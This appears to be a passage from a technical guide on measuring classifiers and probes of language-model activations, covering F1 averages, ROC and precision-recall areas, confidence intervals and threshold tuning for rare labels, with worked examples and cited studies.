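The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. For probe A it is 780,000/1,392,982, or 0.560. Unlike F1, it stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. When true negatives vastly outnumber the other counts, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, which is 0.566 for probe A. On rare labels it therefore usually leads to much the same conclusions as F1. Like F1, it also depends on prevalence, and would rise to 0.802 for probe A on a balanced test set.

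Two other measures are computed from the scores themselves, without choosing a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Average precision, a common summary of this curve, is the mean of the precision at each positive in the list of examples sorted from highest score to lowest.

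Here are ten tokens in order of score, with + for a positive and − for a negative:

+ − + − − − − + − −

The 3 positives and 7 negatives form 21 positive-negative pairs. The first positive ranks above all 7 negatives, the second above 6 and the third above 2, so the area under the ROC curve is (7 + 6 + 2)/21 = 0.714. Precision at the three positives is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, so average precision, the mean of these, is 0.681.

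| Measure | Question it answers | Score without using the input | Probe A | Probe B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | What share of all predictions is correct? | 0.990 (always "no") | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| F1 | How well do the flagged tokens match the positives? | 0.020 (always "yes") | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Balanced accuracy | What would accuracy be if half the tokens were positive? | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.799 |
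| Matthews correlation | How closely do predictions and true answers vary together? | about 0 | 0.560 | 0.668 |
| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a positive outrank a negative? | 0.5 | needs scores | needs scores |
| Average precision | How precise is the list, on average, down to each positive? | about 0.01 | needs scores | needs scores |

Only balanced accuracy ranks probe A first in the table. It fits cases where a miss does great harm and a false alarm does little. F1 and Matthews correlation are better for judging whether a probe's positive predictions correspond to the label.

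### ROC curves or precision-recall curves?

ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. Powers cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that if one classifier's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve. The choice of curve therefore matters for ranking two classifiers only when their curves cross, though it also affects how good a classifier looks.

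Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare. In a simulation, they tested the same classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At a recall of 0.5, one classifier produced 160 false positives with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but its ROC curve did not change.

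They then tested programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. On data from a worm, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve (0.886), but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054. Another program, MiRFinder, had a smaller ROC area (0.772) but about twice the precision-recall area (0.106). Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random in precision. This slightly understates RNAmicro's performance, since a random classifier would have a precision-recall area of about 0.008, but nearly all of RNAmicro's predictions would still be wrong.

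Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Suppose probes A and B are the same probe at two thresholds. Halfway between them, the probe would have about 70 true positives and 70 false positives, so its precision would be about 0.50. A straight line between their precisions of 0.75 and 0.40 gives 0.575, which is too high.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

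ROC area = 1 − mean of f(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of f(t)/q(t)

Here t is a threshold, f(t) is the false-positive rate at t, and q(t) is the share of all examples that score above t. Both means are over thresholds set at the positives' scores. The important difference is that the precision-recall area divides by q(t), which is small when t is high, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more in that area.

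In the list of ten tokens, swapping the second and third corrects a mistake near the top, and swapping the seventh and eighth corrects one lower down. Either swap raises the ROC area from 0.714 to 0.762. Average precision rises from 0.681 to 0.792 with the first swap, but only to 0.698 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general for neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. They conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend the precision-recall area if someone will follow up only the top of the list at high cost, and the ROC area if misses are the main worry or nobody has yet decided how to use the classifier.

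They also found that the precision-recall area can favour one part of the data over another. In a simulation with two groups, the label held for 5% of one group and 1% of the other. They repeatedly generated random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. The ranking improved within both groups when they chose by ROC area, but got worse within the 1% group when they chose by precision-recall area. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the effect was clearer where prevalence differed more. A test set for probing could have the same problem if it mixed, say, news text and computer code, and the label was much rarer in one.

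The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address what a reader learns from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues address which single number to use for choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues accept that the area under a ROC curve can look misleadingly high, but say this doesn't matter when comparing models, because only their order counts. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare positives. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

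Christen and colleagues advise against using the ROC area to compare classifiers because, they report, Hand showed that it amounts to averaging performance over a distribution that differs between classifiers. They leave open whether the precision-recall area has the same weakness. It may, since both areas in the formulas above average over thresholds taken from the classifier's own scores.

The ROC area gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, which is a drawback when the label is rare. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, a false-positive rate above 9.1% means more than 900 false alarms, so precision is below 10% even if the classifier finds every positive. About 91% of the width of the ROC plot lies in that region. Two probes can therefore differ in ROC area because of thresholds at which neither is useful as a detector. That difference may still matter to someone who wants to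 know how much information about the label the activations contain. But average precision is more relevant than ROC area to the claim that a latent is active on words starting with S and on little else.

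## How are the scores of many labels combined into one?

All the measures so far describe a classifier's performance on one label. A study with 768 labels produces 768 F1 scores, and its main result is usually an average of them. When some labels are common and others rare, the choice of average can change the result greatly.

Imagine a table with one row for each example and one column for each label. Every cell holds a yes/no prediction and the true answer. To get a single F1, a researcher can compute F1 for each column and average the results (macro-F1), pool the cells of the whole table (micro-F1), or compute F1 for each row and average those (per-example F1). With L labels and N examples:

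macro-F1 = (1/L) Σₖ 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

micro-F1 = 2 Σₖ TPₖ / Σₖ (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

per-example F1 = (1/N) Σᵢ 2TPᵢ / (2TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ)

Here TPₖ is the number of examples that the classifier correctly flags for label k, and TPᵢ is the number of labels that it correctly predicts for example i. Macro-F1 weights every label equally, however rare. Micro-F1 weights every decision equally, except for correct "no" predictions, which still don't count. Per-example F1 weights every example equally.

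### A common label and a rare one

Suppose a classifier has these results on two labels:

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common label | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Rare label | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| Both, pooled | 902 | 102 | 108 | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.896 |

Macro-F1 is (0.900 + 0.286)/2 = 0.593, and micro-F1 is 1,804/2,014 = 0.896.

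Micro-F1 is close to the common label's F1 because it is an average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by each score's denominator, 2TP + FP + FN. The denominator is 2,000 for the common label and 14 for the rare one, so the rare label has 0.7% of the weight. If the classifier never predicted "yes" for the rare label, micro-F1 would fall only from 0.8957 to 0.8955, but macro-F1 would fall to 0.450.

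Micro-F1 makes sense if every error matters equally, whichever label it concerns. In probing, the aim is usually to find out which properties can be read from the activations. Macro-F1 is more suitable for this because a probe can't get a high score by doing well on only a few common labels.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that researchers often choose a macro measure to treat all classes equally, or simply because their data are imbalanced, but that macro-F1 still changes with how common the classes are. F1 falls as a label gets rarer, so a task with rarer labels will tend to have a lower macro-F1 even if the probes separate positives from negatives equally well. Opitz suggests rescaling the counts as if all classes were equally common. For a yes/no label, this gives the F1 of a balanced test set, which hides most of the false positives on a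 rare label.

If a classifier always picks exactly one class, as a softmax probe for a token's first letter does, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Each wrong answer is a false positive for the letter the probe picked and a false negative for the correct letter. With C correct and E wrong answers, micro-F1 is 2C/(2C + E + E), or C/(C + E). This doesn't hold for 26 separate SAE latents, which may flag several letters or none.

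Some studies report weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores, weighted by each label's number of positives. In the two-label case it is 0.894, so it hides the rare label's score almost as much as micro-F1 does. Opitz shows that weighted F1 can fall when a classifier gets one more example right. Suppose the classifier had raised 98 false alarms on the rare label instead of 2. If we added one more positive for that label to the test set and the classifier found it, weighted F1 would drop from 0.8914 to 0.8908, because the extra positive gives more weight to a label with a very low F1.

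### Micro-F1 and macro-F1 on Reuters news stories

The two averages can differ even more on real data. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, used the language model LLaDA-8B to assign 20 topic labels to Reuters news stories. This was text classification from the model's own answers, not probing, but the averages work the same way.

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words. In one setup, Kumar gave it a story and the list of topics, followed by 20 masked slots for "yes" or "no". For every story in the test set, the model answered "yes" in the first slot, which was for the topic "earn" (company earnings). When Kumar reordered the topics, the error moved to whichever topic came first.

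This setup had a micro-F1 of 41.6 and a macro-F1 of 10.9, both in percent. "Earn" is a common topic, so the constant "yes" was often right, which raised micro-F1. But one label out of 20 can contribute at most 5 points to macro-F1. Kumar then asked about each topic in a separate prompt. Micro-F1 fell slightly to 40.6, while macro-F1 rose to 38.2. Someone who looked only at micro-F1 would conclude that the separate prompts made almost no difference.

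The averages can also rank classifiers differently. These are three more of Kumar's results on the same task, in percent:

| Classifier | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on labelled stories | 83.5 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled stories | 89.4 | 77.6 |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned version, separate prompts | 60.6 | 67.2 |

BERT is 23 points ahead of LLaDA on micro-F1 and 33 points behind on macro-F1. Kumar chose the thresholds for all methods by micro-F1 on a small validation set, and rare topics have little effect on micro-F1. This may have contributed to BERT's low macro-F1, although RoBERTa did well under the same procedure.

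### Grammar labels in multilingual BERT

In their 2021 study of multilingual BERT, Shapiro and colleagues used micro-F1 as an overview and then looked at each label separately. They trained separate probes for seven languages, using 800 sentences per language. Each probe took the activations for one word, summed over its pieces, and predicted labels including part of speech, case, gender and tense. They probed the embedding layer and every second one of the 12 layers after it.

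The best micro-F1 for each language ranged from 0.83 for Turkish to 0.97 for Spanish, and layer 6 did best overall. At that layer, the probes scored between 0.29 and 0.64 higher than probes trained on random labels, so memorisation alone can't explain the results. But Shapiro and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT represents Spanish better than Turkish, because the two languages had different sets of labels and the Spanish training sentences contained about three times as many tokens.

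Shapiro and colleagues scored labels separately because micro-F1 doesn't show which parts of a language's grammar a probe can detect. In one experiment, they trained one shared probe on six of the languages and compared it with the single-language probes. At layer 6, micro-F1 for Spanish fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, but F1 for the nominative case in Spanish fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The nominative label carries so little weight in the Spanish micro-F1 that the probe's near-total failure on it is easy to miss. In their Spanish data, only pronouns carry this label, whereas in Turkish it can also apply to nouns, verbs and adjectives. They suggest that the languages gave the shared probe conflicting signals.

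Separate scores also made it easier to study particular errors. Hebrew writes a preposition, the article "the" and a noun as one word, and after some prepositions the article is only an unwritten change of vowel. The Hebrew probe was worse at detecting these hidden articles than written ones. But 44% of the hidden articles it found were in phrases with an adjective modifying the noun, compared with 26% of those it missed. A Hebrew adjective takes its own article when its noun is definite, which probably helps the probe detect the hidden one.

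Finally, Shapiro and colleagues tested the probes on six languages not used in training. The probes recognised nouns fairly well in these languages, but did poorly on adjectives in Chinese, Tagalog and Yoruba. F1 for the nominative case ranged from 0 to 0.62. The Croatian probe had a micro-F1 of 0.70 on Slovenian, a closely related language. Its F1 for the Slovenian conditional mood was 0.95, and the two languages mark this mood with some of the same auxiliary verbs.

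### Per-example F1

Per-example F1 is the average of every word's F1 score. Suppose a Hebrew pronoun is third person, feminine and singular, and a probe predicts third person, feminine and plural. The probe gets two labels right, adds one wrong label and misses one, so F1 for this pronoun is 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.667.

A mistake lowers per-example F1 more on an example with few labels. If the probe misses one of an example's ten labels and gets the others right, F1 for that example is 0.947, but if it misses an example's only label, F1 is 0. Per-example F1 doesn't give rare labels as much weight as macro-F1 does, because a rare label affects only a few examples. If the number of positives plus the number of positive predictions is the same for every example, per-example F1 equals micro-F1.

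This average is useful when the example matters as a whole, such as when measuring how much of a chess position a set of latents can recover. The chess study that the 768 labels come from reports both a score averaged over labels and one averaged over boards.

F1 can be undefined for an example with no positive labels, just as it can for a label with no positive examples. One dataset that Kumar uses consists of online comments labeled for six kinds of toxic language. The average comment has only 0.2 labels, so at least about 80% of comments have none. If an undefined score counts as 1, a classifier that never predicts "yes" has a per-example F1 of at least about 0.8. If it counts as 0, even a perfect classifier scores at most about 0.2.

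### Three measures called macro-F1

Macro-F1 is usually the mean of the labels' F1 scores, as *How is a data-driven approach better than random choice* (2016) defines it for multilabel tasks. But some papers, including *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), first average precision and recall over the labels and then compute F1 from the two averages. In the two-label case, mean precision is 0.70 and mean recall is 0.55, so the F1 of the averages is 0.616, compared with a mean F1 of 0.593.

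Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the mean F1, and that it can be up to 0.5 higher. They give an exact formula for the gap:

gap = 1 / (L Σₖ (Pₖ + Rₖ)) × Σⱼ Σₖ (PⱼRₖ − PₖRⱼ)² / ((Pⱼ + Rⱼ)(Pₖ + Rₖ))

For the two labels above, the gap is 1/(2 × 2.5) × 2 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.9)²/(1.8 × 0.7) = 0.023. It is zero if the ratio of precision to recall is the same for every label. It is largest when half the labels have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0, and the other half have the reverse.

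In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier correctly labels 100 members of class a and 100 of class b, but also assigns 10,000 members of b to a. Precision is then 0.01 for a and 1 for b, while recall is 1 for a and 0.01 for b. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. If the classifier instead mislabels 5,000 members of each class, both measures are 0.02. Opitz and Burst also show that the two measures can rank classifiers differently. They recommend the mean of the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they use.

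The difference could matter for SAE latents. If some latents are precise but miss most positives, and others find nearly every positive but produce many false positives, the F1 computed from average precision and average recall will be higher than the F1 of any single latent.

Some researchers also use the name macro-F1 for a single yes/no task. They treat "present" and "absent" as two classes, compute F1 for each, and average the two. Probe A has an F1 of 0.533 for "present" and 0.993 for "absent", so its macro-F1 in this sense is 0.763. A classifier that always predicts "no" scores 0.497, so the useful part of the scale begins near 0.5 for a rare label. A reader can estimate F1 for "present" from the reported score M. It is at least 2M − 1, because F1 for "absent" is at most 1. For probe A, this lower bound is 0.526.

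Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) appear to use macro-F1 in this sense in *Probing Chemical Language Models*. They probed models that read molecules written as strings of characters. Each of the 78 yes/no tasks was to detect whether a molecule contains a given substructure, such as a benzene ring, and each task had its own linear probe and macro-F1. They give no formula, but they explain that the measure "weighs each class equally", and the only classes in a yes/no task are "present" and "absent".

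This choice helps with these data because some substructures are very common. About 98% of the test molecules contain a heteroatom (an atom other than carbon or hydrogen). Always predicting "present" gives an F1 of 0.99 for "present", but a macro-F1 of only about 0.49. In contrast, about 1% of the molecules contain a thiocarbonyl group. If a probe for this group had a macro-F1 of 0.75, its F1 for "present" would be only about 0.5. Readers therefore can't compare these scores directly with the F1 that other probing studies report for rare labels.

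### How uncertain is the score of a rare label?

Shapiro and colleagues tested their Spanish probe on a Marathi test set with only one relative pronoun. The probe identified it with no false positives, so its F1 for that label was 1.0. Macro-F1 would give this label as much weight as one with thousands of positives.

A confidence interval shows how little such a result establishes. Recall is a proportion, so we can use the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors". If a classifier finds a share r of n positives, the interval runs between

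[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 positives out of 10, this is (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or 0.49 to 0.94. Such a classifier might miss half of all positives, or hardly any.

| Positives found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
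| 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

The width of the confidence interval for recall depends on the number of positives, not on the size of the test set. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a researcher needs about 100,000 random tokens to get 100 positives. For precision, the width depends on the number of positive predictions, which may be even smaller. In the two-label case, the rare label has a precision of 2/4, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.85.

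The Jaccard index, J, is a simple proportion and F1 isn't, so we can compute a Wilson interval for J and convert its ends to F1. For the rare label, J is 2/12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.45, which converts to 0.09 to 0.62 for F1. If the common label's F1 stayed at 0.90, macro-F1 could be from 0.49 to 0.76, and nearly all of this uncertainty would come from 12 examples.

Averaging F1 over many labels reduces random error. If each label's F1 has a standard error of 0.15 and the errors are independent, the mean over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015. Macro-F1 can therefore be fairly reliable even when the individual labels' scores aren't. But labels that occur on the same tokens may have correlated errors, which cancel less.

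### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping accounts for such dependence. The researcher draws N examples at random, with replacement, from the N examples in the test set, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the score on this sample and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The range covered by the middle 95% of the scores serves as a confidence interval. This works for macro-F1, micro-F1 and per-example F1.

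Each draw should take an example with all its labels, to preserve the relations between them. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, as do board positions from the same chess game, so it is better to draw whole documents or games. To compare two classifiers, the researcher should score both on each new sample and look at the difference between their scores, because a sample that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

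But bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of positives. If a classifier finds all 10 positives of a label, its recall is 1 in every resample that contains any of them, so the bootstrap interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same result starts at 0.72.

Both methods account only for variation from the choice of test examples. Training data and other choices also add variation. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore repeated their probing on three random samples of molecules. Kumar ran the best prompt for the Reuters stories with three random seeds. Micro-F1 averaged 78.1, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and macro-F1 averaged 66.0, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The single run that Kumar first reports scored above these means, with 80.5 for micro-F1 and 68.8 for macro-F1.

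### Minimum support and scores for each label

A label's support is its number of positives, and many studies leave out labels whose support is too low. Karnysheva and colleagues started with 101 substructures and dropped those that appeared fewer than 200 times in the training set or the test set, which left 78. With 200 positives, the 95% interval for a recall of 0.80 is 0.74 to 0.85. They later fine-tuned the models to predict how well molecules dissolve in water. That dataset had only 1,127 molecules, so they lowered the threshold to ten occurrences in its training and test splits, but only 39 substructures remained.

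Requiring a minimum number of positives per label makes the average more stable but excludes the rarest labels. In a test set of 20,000 molecules, a minimum of 200 excludes every substructure with a prevalence below 1%. If rare labels tend to have lower scores, the average will rise with the minimum, and results from studies with different minimums won't be comparable. A larger test set, or extra positives for rare labels, avoids some of these exclusions, but extra positives change the prevalence and therefore the precision.

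The best remedy is to publish TP, FP and FN for every label, including those left out of the average. Readers can then compute micro-F1, macro-F1 under any definition, and a confidence interval for each label. They can also set their own minimum for including a label, or average only the labels that two studies share. Per-example F1 and bootstrapping require the individual predictions, which Shapiro and colleagues said they planned to release with their code.

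## How should the threshold be chosen?

A threshold of 0.5 is best for accuracy if the probe is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often the label holds. For example, 30% of the tokens with a probability of 0.3 should be positive. The 0.5 threshold works because tokens above it are more likely to be positive than negative, and tokens below it are more likely to be negative. The best threshold for F1 is usually lower, because F1 gives more weight to finding a positive than to avoiding a false alarm.

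### Half of the best F1

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged examples plus the number of positives. Suppose we flag one more example, which has probability p of being positive. The denominator grows by 1 whether or not the example is positive. The numerator, 2TP, grows by 2 if it is positive, so by 2p on average. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom increases the fraction only if 2p/1 is larger than the fraction itself. F1 therefore rises only if

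p > F1 / 2

If we flag examples one by one, starting with the highest probability, F1 keeps rising until the next example's probability is below half of the F1 reached so far. The best threshold is therefore half of the best achievable F1, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves.

Suppose a calibrated probe sorts 10,000 tokens, 100 of them positive, into four groups:

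| Tokens in group | Probability | Positives in group | F1 if we flag this group and those above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.543 |
| 9,750 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.020 |

The default threshold of 0.5 flags only the first group and gives an F1 of 0.600. The best F1 is 0.680, reached by lowering the threshold to half that value, 0.34, which also flags the group scored 0.4 but not the group scored 0.1. This adds 40 true positives and 60 false alarms, so accuracy falls from 99.4% to 99.2%.

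Since F1 is at most 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lower for labels that are harder to detect. By the same argument, the best threshold for F-beta is F_β/(1 + β²). *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that this threshold is at most 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.2 for F2 and 0.8 for F0.5.

The best threshold also depends on the other items in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If all the other items have lower probabilities, we should flag it. If there are many other items and they all have a probability of 0.5, we shouldn't flag it, because the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3.

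They also give a rule for scores that aren't probabilities, such as the activations of an SAE latent. We should predict "yes" at a score if the ratio of positives to negatives at that score is at least J, the Jaccard index of the best classifier. This is the same as the probability threshold of F1/2, because a probability of F1/2 corresponds to odds of F1/(2 − F1), which is J.

We don't know the best F1 in advance, so researchers usually try many thresholds on labelled validation data and keep the best one. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015) tested this procedure on simulated data with 25 possible inputs, using classifiers trained with two loss functions. With logistic loss, which logistic regression uses, F1 approached the best possible value as the amount of data grew. With hinge loss, which support vector machines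 use, it didn't, because a classifier that minimises hinge loss learns only whether each probability is above 0.5.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński also prove a limit on how far F1 can fall short of the best possible value. For logistic loss, the shortfall is at most

(√2 / π) × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is how far the average loss is above its minimum. The guarantee is very weak for rare labels. At a prevalence of 1%, the excess loss must be below 0.0000005 to guarantee an F1 within 0.1 of the best.

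Tuning the threshold can't correct a bad ranking. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a test on artificial data with few positives, where the best possible F1 was 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier reached 58.0%. Tuning raised two kinds of support vector machine to 67.5%, but logistic regression reached only 56.5% even with tuning, because a weighted sum of the inputs could not fit the shape of the true probabilities.

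### When a probe has learned nothing

A calibrated but uninformative probe gives every token the same probability, the prevalence π. Its best F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which it gets by always predicting "yes". The rule sets the threshold at half of this, π/(1 + π), which is slightly below π, so every token is flagged. At a prevalence of 1%, every token has a probability of 0.0100 and the threshold is 0.0099.

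Lipton and colleagues warn that this can happen without anyone noticing. They assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, using the words in titles and abstracts. To speed up training, they compressed the word counts, which can remove the signal from very rare words. They then chose thresholds to maximise macro-F1, and the resulting system assigned several very rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.0005 and the threshold was 0.0002, compared with 0.916 and 0.458 for "Humans".

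Macro-F1 hides this behaviour because one label out of 26,853 hardly affects the average. In a probing study, the same behaviour could give a useless probe perfect recall. A simple safeguard is to treat the probe as a failure on any label where its F1 is close to the F1 of always predicting "yes". Predicting "no" on every example for such a label lowers macro-F1 very little.

### Balanced training and class weights

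Researchers often balance the training data for a rare label by discarding negatives (undersampling) or repeating positives (oversampling) until the classes are equal in size. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but makes errors on positives count for more in the loss. When the two classes have equal total weight, a probe learns to predict probabilities as if half of all examples were positive.

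By Bayes' rule, the odds that an example is positive are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by a factor that measures how much the activations favour the label. Balancing changes only the prior odds. If q is the probe's output, π′ the prevalence in training and π the prevalence in the test data, the corrected probability p is given by

log[p / (1 − p)] = log[q / (1 − q)] + log[π / (1 − π)] − log[π′ / (1 − π′)]

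With balanced training, π′ is 0.5 and the last term is zero. At a test prevalence of 1%, the correction is log(1/99), or about −4.6.

| Output of a probe trained on balanced data | True probability at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.910 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the balanced probe flags every token with at least a 1% chance of being positive. In the example with four groups, the best threshold was a true probability of 0.34, which corresponds to an output of 0.98 from this probe.

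For logistic regression, the correction only changes the constant b in the score. It doesn't change the order of the examples, so it has no effect on the ROC area or average precision. Tuning the balanced probe's threshold gives the same yes/no predictions whether or not its probabilities are corrected first.

Medical researchers have tested whether balancing helps in other ways. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) compared logistic regression without balancing to three balanced versions, including one trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial positives. All three strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class, and none had a higher ROC area. The balanced versions had a better balance between recall and specificity, but moving the threshold had a similar effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a similar result for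 1,566 models built on four health databases, where over- and undersampling generally did not increase the ROC area.

Undersampling also discards training data, including 98% of the examples at a prevalence of 1%. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies for classifiers that combine many decision trees. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling increased this gap from 0.008 to 0.395, which Liu attributes largely to the small training sets. The log-odds correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial positives change what the positive class looks like as well as how common it is.

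### Probes for chemical structures

Karnysheva and colleagues trained their probes for molecular substructures on balanced data but tested them on molecules at their natural prevalence. For each substructure, they took a sample of 100,000 molecules and discarded molecules from the larger class until the two classes were the same size. They fitted scikit-learn's logistic regression with nearly all settings at their defaults. For the thiocarbonyl group, which appears in about 1% of test molecules, balancing left only 870 training molecules in one of their three samples.

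They mention no threshold tuning, so the probes presumably used the default of 0.5. For the thiocarbonyl probe, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. If such a probe has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, its F1 for "present" is only 0.28, and its macro-F1 over "present" and "absent" is 0.62.

In preliminary experiments, they found that balancing the training data substantially improved their scores. This is expected at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because a probe trained on a rare label seldom gives a probability that high and so misses most positives. A lower threshold might have worked as well without discarding data, but they don't report that comparison.

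The fixed threshold also complicates one of their main results. Using macro-F1 at each layer, they find that probes detect ring structures much better than other substructures, even in models with random weights. But all 12 ring types appear in at least 11% of test molecules, while about 40 of the other 66 substructures appear in fewer than 10%, so part of the difference may come from prevalence. The text format could also contribute, because it writes atoms in aromatic rings in lowercase. Their comparisons of pretrained and random models on the same substructure are safer, since prevalence is the same for both. Most pretrained models did better, especially in the upper layers.

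### Probes for news sources

Poliakov and Shvai (2026), in *Probe, Don't Prompt*, used class weights and tuned the threshold for a probe that predicts which news outlets a search system should look in to answer a question. The probe uses activations from a small language model, averaged over the words of the question. TechCrunch was a correct outlet for 1,190 of the 2,556 questions, but 26 of the 49 outlets had fewer than 20 positives each, and the rarest had two.

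For an outlet with n positives among N questions, they weighted each positive by N/(2n) and each negative by N/(2(N − n)), which gives the two classes the same total weight. A positive counts 1.15 times as much as a negative for TechCrunch and 1,277 times as much for the rarest outlet.

They split the questions into five parts by iterative stratification, which spreads each label's positives as evenly as possible over the parts. The outlet with two positives can still appear in at most two of the five. They trained on four parts and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every question. They then tried 18 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.90 and chose the single threshold for all outlets that gave the highest micro-F1. The best thresholds for the four language models were between 0.70 and 0.80.

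| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.970 | 0.892 |
| Probe on SmolLM2-360M | 0.969 | 0.885 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.967 | 0.891 |
| Probe on SmolLM2-135M | 0.963 | 0.881 |
| Search for the outlet's name in the question | 0.957 | 0.942 |

The probes beat a plain text search on micro-F1 but do worse on macro-F1. Poliakov and Shvai conclude that the probes' remaining errors are concentrated in the rarest outlets. Adding a hidden layer to the probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered macro-F1 from 0.892 to 0.830.

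The class weights may be part of the problem. If the log-odds correction holds, an output of 0.75 means a true probability of 0.72 for TechCrunch, but only 0.023 for an outlet with 20 positives and 0.002 for the rarest outlet, so the shared threshold is much more lenient for rare outlets. Correcting each outlet's outputs before applying the threshold would remove this difference, but it might not raise macro-F1 much, because a handful of positives is too few to train a probe reliably.

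### One threshold for each label, or one for all?

Macro-F1 is the mean of the labels' F1 scores, so each label can have its own threshold without affecting the others. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for a label is half of its best F1, which is 0.45 for a label with a best F1 of 0.9 and 0.1 for a label with a best F1 of 0.2.

Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels, so the argument for flagging one more example applies to every pair of example and label. Flagging a pair raises micro-F1 if the label's probability for that example is above half of the current micro-F1. This rule is the same for every label, so the best choice is a single threshold for all of them. Kotłowski and Dembczyński prove their guarantee for micro-F1 with a single shared threshold, and *Probabilistic Label Trees for Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2020) draws the same distinction between the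 two averages.

Maximizing macro-F1 and maximizing micro-F1 can require opposite predictions on the same label. If a probe has learned nothing about a label with a prevalence of 1%, flagging every example gives the highest macro-F1. But if the micro-F1 over all labels is 0.8, the shared threshold for maximizing micro-F1 is 0.4, and the probe flags no examples. A study that reports both averages should state which one it used to choose its thresholds.

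Choosing a separate threshold for each label is risky when a label has few positives. As we move down a ranked list of validation examples, F1 rises only when we reach a positive, so the best threshold is always right after a positive. A label with two positives therefore has only two candidate thresholds, and a single unusual token can determine the threshold.

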